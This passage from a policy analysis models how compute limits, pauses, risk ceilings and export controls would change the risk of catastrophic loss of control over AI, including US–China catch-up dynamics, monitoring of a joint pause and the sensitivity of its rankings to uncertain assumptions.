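Gan chose κ to make the companies race at the speed he had already assumed, so the model doesn't show that real companies race for this reason. The gain from a common rule also depends on how dangerous AI is. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the rule lowers it to about 4 percent.

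Competition can also weaken a safety research rule. Requiring every company to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety lowers the risk to 46 percent if the companies keep their old pace. In the racing model, they respond to the lower danger by speeding up, and the risk is 54 percent. The White House Accord sets up safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so the incentive to race remains.

### How long a lead lasts

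A common rule for American companies doesn't bind Chinese ones. In his model of two countries, Gan gives the follower two ways to gain capability, F_B:

dF_B/dt = own research + δ·(F − F_B)

The last term is diffusion, the progress the follower gets from the leader, whose capability is F. It could come from published papers, stolen methods or distillation. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month, so it adds less as the gap shrinks.

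This is why a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. At first it copies quickly, but towards the end it has little left to copy and has to rely on its own slower research. If that research ran at a constant speed, the catch-up time would be

T = ln(1 + u)/δ

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research on the day the leader stops.

In Gan's main scenario, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Gan inferred this figure, which nobody has measured, from the AI Futures Project's judgments that China is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If research speed is constant and catching up takes 12 months, a four-month lead implies that 94 percent of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, and an eight-month lead implies 58 percent.

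A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if its research moves at least as fast as the follower's own. At equal capability, the follower's research is 13 percent as fast as the leader's at full speed. Because research speed grows with the square root of compute, the leader can match the follower's speed with about 0.86 percent of its compute. The 0.06 percent share that is best for the three companies is far too low, and the follower would overtake them after about 14 months.

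### Domestic limits that raise global risk

A limit may not lower the risk even if the leader stays ahead. The ceiling on monthly risk and the lag on models used for research both raise the combined risk when a rival keeps racing, although they make the leader's own AI safer. When the follower is ignored, the ceiling cuts the risk from 75 percent to 65 percent and the lag cuts it to 68 percent. Gan's fuller results break down the sources of danger under each rule.

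| Rule for the leader | Risk from both countries | Catastrophe starts with the leader | Catastrophe starts with the follower | Risk if the follower's danger continues after the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 percent | 67 | 13 | 99 percent |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29 percent | 19 | 10 | 94 percent |
| Compute floors, 5 percent for capability research | 41 percent | 11 | 31 | 86 percent |
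| Compute floors, 0.85 percent for capability research | 67 percent | 4 | 64 | 67 percent |
| Nine-month or similar model lag | 87 percent | 51 | 36 | 97 percent |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97 percent | 49 | 47 | 99 percent |

The ceiling and the lag do badly because they let the follower get close to the leader late in the takeoff. An early pause also lets the follower catch up, but at a level where AI is still fairly safe.

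A stricter limit can be worse. Lowering the floor for capability research from 5 percent of compute to 0.85 percent makes the leader's own AI safer, but the takeoff lasts 47 months and the follower's AI becomes the main danger. Even the 5 percent floors use up most of the leader's safety margin. At the narrowest point, the follower could catch up in four and a half months if the leader halted.

The first four columns assume that the danger from both countries ends when either one completes its takeoff, for example because the winner can defend everyone against the other's AI. If the follower remains dangerous after the leader's takeoff, a year's pause by the leader lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. Sharing safety research matters far more in that case. With floors that leave 7.7 percent of compute for capability research, the risk is 90 percent if the follower does half as much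 safety research, 51 percent if it does as much as the leader would at full speed, and 35 percent if it keeps its own program and also adopts half of what the leader learns.

### Would pacing give China the lead?

The usual objection to an American limit is that China would keep going and take over. In December 2026, ChinaTalk published an analysis of how such a limit would affect the pace of Chinese AI.

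The analysis uses an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. On past trends, that advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks distillation lets Chinese companies close about half of that lead, which fits Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months at public release. ChinaTalk would add two months to the gap because American companies use models internally before releasing them.

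Distillation is only part of what followers gain. ChinaTalk uses "drafting", a term from cycling, for all the advantages of following the leader. For example, a Chinese company can wait a few months and buy the same training data for a fraction of the price. ChinaTalk therefore puts the total benefit slightly above IFP's figure, which leads to its estimate that the gap would be 13 to 14 months without drafting.

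These figures are consistent with Gan's 12-month catch-up time. A country whose own research is 13 to 14 months behind would take that long to reach the leader's present level without more help, and somewhat less time if it could still copy existing models.

If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, each halving of American compute would shorten the American lead by a little over three months, since 16 is four doublings. Unless China slowed down too, a tenfold cut would eventually shorten the lead by nearly 11 months, which is more than the present lead. ChinaTalk expects China to slow down, and concludes that limits on compute or on research methods would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

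Delaying the release of finished models differs from limiting capability research, because companies keep improving AI internally. If American companies held each new model back six months longer, Chinese companies would have to learn from models six months older. The true gap between them might stay the same or grow. But a release delay doesn't reduce the danger from AI inside the companies, so it can't replace a limit on capability research.

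There could be more room for a slowdown if rivals did less distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of leading ones. American companies have started to restrict it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects people to find ways around them. ChinaTalk points out that coding skill is hard to protect from distillation, because developers still see the code and the actions a model takes even when its reasoning is hidden. Coding is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

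In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes a passage in which Amodei accepts that Chinese projects that don't slow down will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to allow a slowdown and got no clear answer. She thinks fear of China will make any lead feel too small, so policies meant to make room for a slowdown may never produce one.

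The AI Futures Project replies that China may choose to slow down because it also wants AI to be safe. The group's fallback is to let American companies speed up again, which works only if officials notice the danger and the companies restart before China catches up. Under the 5 percent floors, China could catch up in as little as four and a half months.

In The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Amodei argues that an international speed limit on self-improving AI, slowing it from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. This supports a mild limit that both sides accept, but it doesn't settle how much one country can safely do alone.

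A common reply to the objection is that safety rules cost little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues this for rules on testing, disclosure and whistleblowers, which cost a tiny fraction of what a training run does. The argument doesn't apply to compute limits, because they work by slowing companies down.

### Export controls as a test case

American chip export controls are the main real-world example of a compute restriction that has changed over several years, and they show how hard it is to make a stated limit effective.

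| Date | Change | Main ways around the controls |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips sent to China | Less capable chips; orders through affiliates abroad |
| October 2023 | A broader definition of restricted chips; licences for exports to 43 countries | Renting chips abroad; smuggling |
| 2025 | Withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Framework; one-year suspension of a rule on affiliates | Renting chips abroad; smuggling |
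| November 2026 | Licences for large-scale remote access by Chinese companies; licences for chips sent to five more countries | Stockpiles; Chinese chips; smaller or undeclared rentals |

The 2023 change replaced a test based on the speed of connections between chips with one based on computing power relative to chip size, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). It also barred Chinese companies from ordering chips through affiliates abroad. The companies turned to renting chips instead. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips while demand in China fell.

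Some changes had little to do with AI. In November 2025 the US government suspended a rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those on the list. According to K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025), this was part of trade negotiations with China. Governments can also bargain with a schedule of compute limits, even one that was meant to be fixed.

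The November 2026 rule is meant to stop the renting. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad and counts linked data centres together. So a company can't avoid the limit just by dividing its work between connected sites.

By then, according to IFP estimates quoted in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, remote access supplied nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth. If China lost both of these restricted sources and the loss fell evenly on its developers, they would be less than three months further behind, based on the rough relation between compute and lead given above.

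Some companies expect a much larger effect because they depend more on rented chips. Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, has released a major model about every six months. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the interval could grow to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas compute (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Zhipu, another Chinese developer, missed its November date for GLM-5.5 and may not release it until 2027.

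It is hard to tell how much the chip controls contributed to these delays. The new rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already rent chips to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. GLM-5.5 was already late, partly because American safeguards had made distillation harder. The reports also rely on unnamed sources, and most of the delays are forecasts.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests a way to separate the causes. He says that distillation safeguards mainly affect post-training, so they should delay smaller updates first. Losing compute should mainly delay the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models. Release dates in 2027 could only partly test this because companies are changing their behaviour. For example, Moonshot has started to distil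 models from Google and Meta and is looking for chips to rent in Europe.

China has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, which the United States approved for sale, to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. The memory bandwidth of Chinese chips rose by about 24 percent a year between 2017 and 2025, compared with 13 percent for chips made elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. A limit on imports can loosen without any change in the law as domestic production replaces the chips it blocks, but only a fifth of the advanced memory that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT produces is usable.

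Gan's equations suggest that restricting what a follower learns can delay it more than restricting its chips. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3, because the effect of slower growth takes time to build up.

### Why a joint pause gets harder to keep

If both countries pause, neither falls behind, so they can wait longer. In Gan's scenario, a one-year joint pause lowers the risk of catastrophe to 27 percent, a two-year pause to 7 percent and a three-year pause to 2.3 percent. These figures assume that the danger ends when one country completes its takeoff. If the danger continues until both have finished, the risk after a two-year pause is 79 percent.

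Each country also has to trust that the other isn't secretly advancing. The number of chips keeps growing while capability stands still, so a secret project that starts later can move faster. If the follower started one at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch the leader. If it started a year into the pause, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover the project and restart its own research, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

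Gan uses a small game to work out when this breaks the agreement. He gives each country a value of 2.5 for joint restraint, 3.2 for a secret advance that succeeds, 1.0 for an open race and 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances. Monitoring discovers a secret advance at a rate of m per month, and w is the number of months in which the other country can still respond. The calculation has three steps:

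1. The chance of catching a cheater in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating stops being worthwhile if m is at least ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or 0.383/w.
2. Joint restraint is worth 1.5 more than an open race, and monitoring costs 27m. Neither country will therefore pay for more than m = 1.5/27, or 0.056.
3. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months.

The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months after month 18.9 of the pause. From then on, monitoring strong enough to prevent cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries. The date depends heavily on the terms:

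| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps by making the joint pause safer and so more valuable to both countries. Cheaper monitoring lets them check more often. Month 31.8 is close to the end of the planned 36-month pause, and by then the scheduled restart would come before a secret project could catch up.

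Growth in the chip supply matters even more. The next table shows the results of Gan's equations if the supply grows more slowly from the first day of the pause. His other assumptions are unchanged, and the pause is long enough for the limit to matter.

| Chips during the pause | Catch-up time at the start | Catch-up time after two years | How long cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double every 6 months | 12.0 months | 5.7 months | 18.9 months |
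| Double every year | 13.3 months | 9.4 months | About 3.5 years |
| Double every 2 years | 14.2 months | 11.9 months | About 7 years |
| No growth | 15.1 months | 15.1 months | No limit from this cause |

A strict cap on how countries use their chips doesn't have this effect, because a country that breaks the agreement can ignore the cap and take chips away from its customers. A long pause therefore needs a limit on chip production as well as on use. In this example, cooperation would end before the five-year pause in Plan A did if chips doubled every six months or every year, but not if they doubled every two years. If production can't be limited, the countries could plan an earlier restart or require faster detection as the pause goes on.

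The dates deserve little confidence. Gan says he has no evidence to guide the values he gives each country, and the game uses milder risks than the rest of his scenario. With the scenario's risks, an open race is so deadly at first that a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than restart. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation is worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

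The game also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In the underlying scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts and still completes the takeoff first. In that case, the follower would gain much less from cheating, unless it could use its temporary lead to do lasting damage. The shrinking response time is a more reliable result than the date, because it depends only on a growing supply of chips that a cheater could use.

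### Compute that inspectors miss

In Gan's example, the minimum level of monitoring that deters cheating still leaves a secret project with a 68 percent chance of succeeding. A government that cares more about catastrophe than about the payoffs in the game would want a much better chance of catching such a project, which depends on how many chips the project could hide.

The AI Futures Project calls chips outside an agreement's monitoring "dark compute" and wants governments to limit them early, but its proposal doesn't estimate how many there might be. IFP estimates that smuggled chips make up about a fifth of China's compute. This shows that large numbers can escape export controls, but it isn't an estimate of how many would escape monitoring under a treaty. The Chinese government may know where many of the smuggled chips are and would have to declare them under an agreement, though it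 could also hide chips more effectively than smugglers can.

Scher and colleagues had doubts about whether inspectors could find clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer. At the speed they assume for their 16-chip limit, 100 hidden H100s would reach the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about four months. A thousand would reach it in 12 days and could do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year.

If inspectors can miss 1,000 chips, lowering the legal ceiling far below 3 × 10^25 FLOP does little to delay a determined cheater's first dangerous model, though it still reduces the danger from everyone who obeys. Inspectors would have to get better at finding small clusters for a lower ceiling to delay cheaters more.

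In the same way, hidden chips limit how strict a cap on research can be. In Gan's equations, a secret project with 1 percent of a country's compute would do research at 14 percent of full speed, slightly faster than the follower in his model does on its own. Cutting the legal share from 5 percent to 1 percent would slow open research to the same pace, and any further cut would make it slower than the secret project. If a fifth of the country's chips were hidden, the secret project could run at 63 percent of full speed, and even the 5 percent cap would be far stricter than the country could enforce.

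A fixed stock of hidden chips also becomes more useful as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, 1,000 hidden chips can do after three years what would have taken 27,000 at the start. Stopping chip production doesn't remove chips that disappeared before the agreement began, so governments would need to start recording chip ownership well before they expect to impose a strict limit.

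## Which assumptions reverse the ranking of schedules

Only some of the uncertain inputs change which schedule helps most. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, every limit on compute prevents less harm, but the best limit can stay the same. If safety research becomes much more productive as AI improves, however, a ceiling on monthly risk can go from one of the worst rules to the best. Evidence about research productivity is therefore more useful for choosing between schedules than evidence about baseline risk.

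### Ways to test a ranking

The simplest test changes one assumption at a time, but it can miss the effect of changing several together. In Gan's timing comparison, assuming either that late research is more productive or that early knowledge fades barely moved the best date for a pause, but assuming both moved it by nine months.

Analysts can also look for a break-even value, at which two schedules tie. For example, the low fixed cap and the high falling cap tie when algorithmic progress is fourfold per year. A government then needs only enough evidence to tell whether the actual value is above or below break-even.

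Monte Carlo simulation varies all the inputs at once. A computer draws a value for each input from a plausible range, calculates the risk under every schedule, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show each schedule's average risk and how often it has the lowest risk.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* applies this method to an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, who multiplied six probabilities to get a 5 percent chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI. When the model allows for more uncertainty about each probability, the median falls to about 0.75 percent, but the average barely changes. If the model instead multiplied the chances of solving six problems, all of which must be solved to avoid catastrophe, more uncertainty would seem to make catastrophe more likely. A ranking by medians can therefore depend on how the analyst framed the question, so schedules should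 be compared by average risk.

The simulation also draws the six probabilities independently, although they are probably related. Comparing schedules this way would create the same problem. Anyone who thinks alignment is hard will probably expect both that safety research achieves little and that its lessons fail on stronger AI. Drawing these inputs independently would produce too few cases in which both are bad.

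If the equations are wrong, none of these tests helps, and analysts have to compare whole models instead. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* suggests treating disagreement between models like disagreement between experts.

### Ten versions of Gan's scenario

Gan compares six rules in his main scenario and in nine variations on it. Seven change how safety research works, and two add danger after the takeoff. In each version he adjusts the rules so that they delay AI by up to a year, except for the safety floor, which moves compute from customers to safety research and causes no delay. He also rescales AI's danger in each version to keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent.

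The table gives the fall in risk in percentage points. A negative number means that the rule raises risk.

| Version | Compute floors | Pause with safety research | Pause, all chips serve customers | Risk ceiling | Model lag | Safety floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 58.6 | 54.8 | 12.3 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 29.1 |
| Safety research a quarter as productive | 15.3 | 20.8 | 6.4 | −24.5 | −12.1 | 7.4 |
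| Half as productive | 34.7 | 35.0 | 8.2 | −20.8 | −6.4 | 14.9 |
| 1.5 times as productive | 68.1 | 65.5 | 16.7 | 60.1 | 20.3 | 41.0 |
| Productivity triples as AI improves | 63.2 | 55.3 | 13.4 | 65.0 | 18.9 | 35.9 |
| Half of early knowledge stops working | 47.2 | 41.9 | 9.5 | −1.9 | −0.1 | 21.3 |
| Safety research speeds up as total compute grows | 70.9 | 67.8 | 16.6 | 73.7 | 36.0 | 43.7 |
| A fifth of safety compute also advances capability | 58.6 | 48.7 | 12.3 | −23.9 | 6.8 | 27.7 |
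| A quarter of the danger comes after takeoff | 60.3 | 54.3 | 11.2 | 19.8 | 12.4 | 30.2 |
| Final AI stays dangerous after takeoff | 64.3 | 55.5 | 11.8 | 52.3 | 29.8 | 32.9 |

The compute floors do best in six versions, and the pause with safety research and the ceiling do best in two each. The floors lower risk by 15 to 71 points, and the pause with safety research lowers it by 21 to 68. The lag's effect ranges from raising risk by 12 points to lowering it by 36, and the ceiling's ranges from raising it by more than 24 points to lowering it by nearly 74.

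The lag does worst when safety research is a quarter as productive. It adds months mostly late in the takeoff, and when research is this weak, the company learns too little in those months to offset the added exposure.

The ceiling also does worst when research is weak. Under Gan's ceiling, a company slows down until its hazard is low enough, then speeds up as its safety knowledge grows. If knowledge grows slowly, takeoff under a strict ceiling would take far longer than a year, so he has to loosen the ceiling. The company then spends many months at a high hazard, and the total risk reaches 99.5 percent. Since the takeoff lasts at most 30 months, the hazard must average at least 0.17 a month, compared with a ceiling of 0.049 in the main scenario.

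The ceiling does almost as badly if a fifth of safety compute also advances capability. A company that slows down moves chips from capability research to safety research, but under this assumption those chips still make its AI stronger. By Gan's equations, once the company has to go slower than about 46 percent of its available speed, it must also cut safety research and give the chips to customers, so it learns less when it most needs to learn.

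The ceiling does best when safety research becomes more productive as AI or compute grows, because a delay then produces the most knowledge if it comes late. The AI Futures Project expects stronger AI to make safety research more productive, which helps explain why it prefers a ceiling.

Danger after the takeoff also favours late delay. If a quarter of the danger comes after the takeoff, the ceiling's benefit almost doubles. In the last row, the final AI is at first as dangerous after the takeoff as it was just before the takeoff ended, and it becomes safer only as research continues. In that case, about 83 percent of the full-speed hazard comes after the takeoff, and the ceiling lowers risk by 52 points, while the floors lower it by 64.

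Gan doesn't say how likely each version is, so these ranges aren't confidence intervals, and a rule that wins in six of ten versions doesn't have a 60 percent chance of being best. He also starts each pause on the best date for that version, a date that a government couldn't know in advance.

All ten versions split the takeoff's danger evenly between state hazard (from having AI in use) and step hazard (from moving to stronger AI), and the ranking of the two leading rules depends on that split. In Gan's equations, if all the danger were state hazard, the pause with safety research would leave an 18 percent risk and the floors 19 percent. If it were all step hazard, the pause would leave 22 percent and the floors 13.5 percent. The overhang from a pause speeds the company through the dangerous levels, which reduces only the state hazard.

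The ceiling's low rank depends even more on how companies comply. In the main scenario, the ceiling leaves a risk of about 65 percent. But a company could meet the same ceiling, with the same one-year delay, by pausing for a year and putting all its spare compute into safety during and after the pause. That plan left a 2 percent risk in the earlier example. Customers would lose less under a plan that starts with 7.5 months of safety research. They would lose about 4 percent of the value of five years of service, and the risk would be 8 percent. The ceiling ranks poorly in the table because Gan assumes that companies meet it by slowing down late, although they could prepare early.

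### Fixed or rescaled danger

An analyst who halves research productivity can either keep AI's danger fixed, which lets the full-speed risk rise, or rescale the danger to keep that risk at 75 percent, as in the ten versions. This choice can reverse the ranking of schedules. Gan tests the ceiling both ways, leaving it at 0.049 a month.

| Productivity of safety research | Full speed, danger rescaled | Ceiling, danger rescaled | Full speed, danger fixed | Ceiling, danger fixed |
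|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in Gan's fit | 75 percent | 65 percent | 75 percent | 65 percent |
| Half | 75 percent | 82 percent | 94 percent | 88 percent |
| A quarter | 75 percent | 95 percent | 98 percent | 99 percent |

At half productivity, the ceiling raises risk by 7 points if the danger is rescaled and lowers it by 5 if the danger is fixed. The ceiling holds the monthly hazard down in both cases, so the cumulative hazard under it is fairly similar, at 1.7 with rescaled danger and 2.1 with fixed. The cumulative hazard at full speed differs much more, at 1.4 and 2.7, so it is below the ceiling's hazard in the first case and above it in the second. The delay is 25 months with rescaled danger and 33 with fixed.

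Assuming that danger is fixed is a better guide to how a government should respond to new evidence. If a promising alignment method fails, people learn that research is less productive than they hoped, but AI hasn't become any safer.

### Baseline risk and the length of the takeoff

Lowering the full-speed risk in Gan's equations multiplies every hazard by the same number. If the government lowers the ceiling in proportion, each rule still removes the same fraction of the cumulative hazard, so the order of the rules can't change. The main scenario's results then give these remaining risks:

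| Full-speed risk | Compute floors | Pause with safety research | Risk ceiling, lowered in proportion | Model lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 16 | 20 | 65 | 68 |
| 25 percent | 3.6 | 4.6 | 19 | 21 |
| 10 percent | 1.4 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 8.3 |
| 5 percent | 0.7 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

Gan's own test at the lower risks covers only how productive safety research must be for a company to keep within both the ceiling and a one-year limit on delay. Below 57 percent of his fitted productivity, no policy can meet both limits under any of the four baselines. The matching ceiling falls from 0.049 a month at 75 percent to 0.0018 at 5 percent.

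If AI were less dangerous, with a full-speed risk of 5 percent, the hazard would peak at about 0.044 a month, and a ceiling fixed at 0.049 would never slow companies down. Compute floors would still slow them, whether or not the danger justified it.

Baseline risk matters more for whether to restrict AI at all. If the full-speed risk is 5 percent and safety research is a quarter as productive as in the fit, the floors lower risk by only 1.7 percentage points. The year's delay would cancel more than half of that benefit if there were a 1 percent yearly chance of some other catastrophe that safe AI would have prevented.

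The takeoff could also be much longer than 18 months. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's published forecasts have medians of 9 to 18 months but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. When he doubles the takeoff to 36 months and refits the scenario, all but one of his main comparisons keep their direction. The exception is the ceiling at half productivity with rescaled danger, which lowers risk by 0.3 points instead of raising it by 6.6. When research achieves nothing, the floors still raise risk, but by 1.7 points instead of 5.4, and the lag raises it by 14.5 instead of 16.8.

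The floors also leave less risk than the pause when safety research is included. At the fitted productivity, Gan's equations and settings for the longer takeoff give a remaining risk of about 7 percent under the floors and 24 percent under the pause. The floors gain more from this research because it gets extra compute for 48 months, compared with 30 under the pause.

A longer takeoff changes the best date for a pause much more than it changes the order of the rules. If half of early knowledge fades, the best start date moves from month 2.1 to month 21.3. If research productivity also triples, it moves from month 9.2 to month 26.1, and waiting for that date lowers risk by 6 points instead of 3. The change is smaller when measured by capability, since the company has covered 26 percent of the capability range at the later date, compared with 18 percent in the shorter takeoff. This is another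 reason to prefer capability triggers to fixed dates.

### What the models leave out

Each of the ten versions has a single AI frontier. When Gan adds a country that keeps racing, the pause does better than the floors, and the ceiling and the lag raise the combined risk. A rival can therefore reverse the ranking even if every assumption about safety research is right.

Gan also assumes that companies' compute grows at the same rate under every rule. Compute floors limit the share of chips that goes to capability research, so a company can regain speed by buying more chips. He compares this to environmental standards that limit pollution per unit of output, which can lead firms to produce more. By his equations, the floors would delay the end of the takeoff by 6 months instead of 12 if they led companies to double their compute every four months instead of every six. If the floors made chips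 a worse investment and doubling took a year, the takeoff would last 42 months. While a cap on the absolute amount of research compute is in force, a company can't regain speed by buying more chips.

Perfect compliance is another generous assumption. If a company under the floors secretly uses half of its safety compute for capability research, the takeoff in Gan's equations lasts 23 months instead of 30, and the risk is 45 percent instead of 16. A company that honestly used a quarter of its compute for safety would reach the same risk without slowing down at all. The AI Futures Project's publication requirement is meant to remove the incentive for this kind of cheating, so the result depends as much on whether that requirement works as on the percentages in the rule.

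The catastrophe in Gan's model is loss of control over AI. The AI Futures Project also focuses on existential risk, but it mentions slowing down to build safeguards against misuse and to find ways to cope with job losses as well. Counting misuse could change the ranking, because a pause that sends every chip to customers gives more people access to existing AI, while a pause with safety research doesn't. A workshop described in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* raised the possibility that rapid change could end in catastrophe without any AI system seeking power. Slower progress might reduce that danger even if alignment research achieved nothing.

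### Which inputs matter most

The next table orders the inputs roughly by how much they can change the ranking. The order is a judgment, because the tests cover different rules and ranges.

| Input | What it can reverse | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How companies meet a risk ceiling | Moves the ceiling from near the bottom to the top | None; no government has run one |
| A rival that keeps racing | Puts the pause ahead of the floors; makes the ceiling and lag harmful | Fair for the present gap, poor for how much the rival learns from the leader |
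| Whether safety research speeds up with better AI or more compute | Puts the ceiling first | Expert opinion |
| Productivity of safety research today | Makes the ceiling and lag harmful at half the fitted value | None in units of hazard |
| Algorithmic progress | Decides between a low fixed cap and a high falling one | Many estimates, roughly 2x to 50x a year |
| Whether early lessons work on later AI | With faster late research, moves the best pause later | None for much stronger AI |
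| Source and steepness of the danger | Swaps floors and pause; decides whether an overhang helps | None |
| Length of the takeoff | Moves the best date; mostly keeps the order of the rules | Forecasts that range from months to many years |
| Full-speed risk | Mainly decides whether any limit is worth its cost | Surveys and forecasts that disagree widely |

The best-measured inputs, algorithmic progress and the gap between countries, are estimated from data on existing models. Nobody has comparable data on safety research. Even a rough measurement of its productivity could help settle whether the ceiling and the lag are useful, because they switch from helpful to harmful somewhere between half and all of Gan's fitted value. The floors become harmful only at about a fourteenth of that value, so they would still help if the estimate were much further off.

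### Several models, one source

Gan's papers on pacing use the same takeoff equations and take their main targets from one blog post by the AI Futures Project. That post gave its figures for the takeoff and its risks only "for the sake of example". When Gan adds a rival country, the rival's lag and catch-up time come from the same post.

These papers agree that an early pause works, but they use much the same calculation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Suppose four independent models each had a 70 percent chance of being right about whether a rule helps, and nobody had a prior view. If all four showed a benefit, the chance that the rule helped would be about 97 percent, but it would still be 70 percent if they all rested on one shared calculation. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* similarly warns against counting arguments, because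 many of them share assumptions.

Analyses that use the same numbers can also rank the schedules differently. The AI Futures Project ranks a well-run ceiling above the floors, and Gan's model reverses that order. They make different assumptions about how companies would respond to a ceiling and how useful late research would be, and better estimates of takeoff length or baseline risk wouldn't resolve those differences.

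Some of the results are proofs and need no outside confirmation, such as the proof that slowing down at every level raises risk if safety research achieves nothing. The ranking of the rules is not proved. To test it independently, a different group would need to write its own equations for safety research and ask other forecasters for the inputs.

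## Choosing between schedules under uncertainty

A government has to choose a schedule before anybody knows how fast algorithms will improve or how much safety research will achieve. It can use any of several decision rules to choose, and people who accept the same estimates can arrive at different schedules if they use different rules.

### Average delay and average risk

The running example compares the low fixed cap (10^24 FLOP) with the high falling cap (10^26 FLOP, halving every year), and danger again begins at 10^28 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability is equally likely to fall 3x, 6x or 16x a year, the high falling cap delays danger by 5.9 years on average and the low fixed cap by 5.6. A government that wanted the longest average delay would therefore choose the high falling cap.

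To compare risks, the example needs an assumption about what delay achieves. Let the cumulative hazard without any delay be ln 4, which gives a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and let each year of delay multiply it by e^(−0.3), or about 0.74. Ignore any danger during the wait. After T years of delay, the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H), with H = ln 4 · e^(−0.3T)

Both the 75 percent and the 0.3 are illustrative.

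| Algorithmic progress | Low fixed cap: delay | Low fixed cap: risk | High falling cap: delay | High falling cap: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 8.4 years | 10.6% | 11.4 years | 4.5% |
| 6x | 5.1 years | 25.7% | 4.2 years | 32.6% |
| 16x | 3.3 years | 40.1% | 2.2 years | 51.0% |
| Average | 5.6 years | 25.4% | 5.9 years | 29.4% |

The low fixed cap has a shorter average delay than the high falling cap, but also a lower average risk. Each extra year of delay removes 26 percent of the remaining hazard, so little is left to remove after eight years. With 3x progress, the high falling cap adds three years to an already long delay, which lowers the risk by only 6 points. With faster progress, it shortens an already short delay by about a year, which raises the risk by 7 points at 6x and 11 points at 16x.

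This result depends on how much delay helps. If a year of delay removed less than about 13 percent of the hazard, late years would be worth nearly as much as early ones, and the high falling cap would have the lower average risk. The result still holds if we subtract from the delay the time that unrestricted developers would have needed to reach the danger level. The average risks then rise to 31 and 35 percent, in the same order.

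### Worst cases and regret

A government that doesn't trust the equal probabilities could choose the schedule with the better worst case. Both schedules do worst when algorithms improve 16x a year, and in that case the low fixed cap gives a longer delay and a lower risk.

Another approach is to minimise regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have been. The government works out the largest regret each schedule could cause and picks the schedule with the smallest.

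| Decision rule | Choice if the government measures delay | Choice if it measures risk |
|---|---|---|
| Best average | High falling cap (5.9 against 5.6 years) | Low fixed cap (25 against 29 percent) |
| Best worst case | Low fixed cap (3.3 against 2.2 years) | Low fixed cap (40 against 51 percent) |
| Smallest largest regret | High falling cap (1.1 against 3.0 years) | Low fixed cap (6 against 11 points) |

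In this example, the choice of measure matters more than the choice of rule. All three rules favour the low fixed cap if the government measures risk, but two of them favour the high falling cap if the government measures delay. Risk is the better measure because the delay is meant to reduce risk.

The problem with measuring regret in years of delay is clearer if we add a fourth possibility, twofold progress. The high falling cap then holds forever, so the regret from choosing the low fixed cap is infinite in years. The regret is only 2.5 points in risk, because the low fixed cap already lasts 13 years.

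A rule that ignores probabilities gives the same choice even when new evidence changes them. Suppose the government becomes more confident in 3x progress and divides the remaining probability equally between 6x and 16x. The high falling cap has the lower average risk once the probability of 3x progress passes 59 percent. Under the worst-case rule, the government would still choose the low fixed cap at 99 percent.

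### Fixed and adaptive schedules

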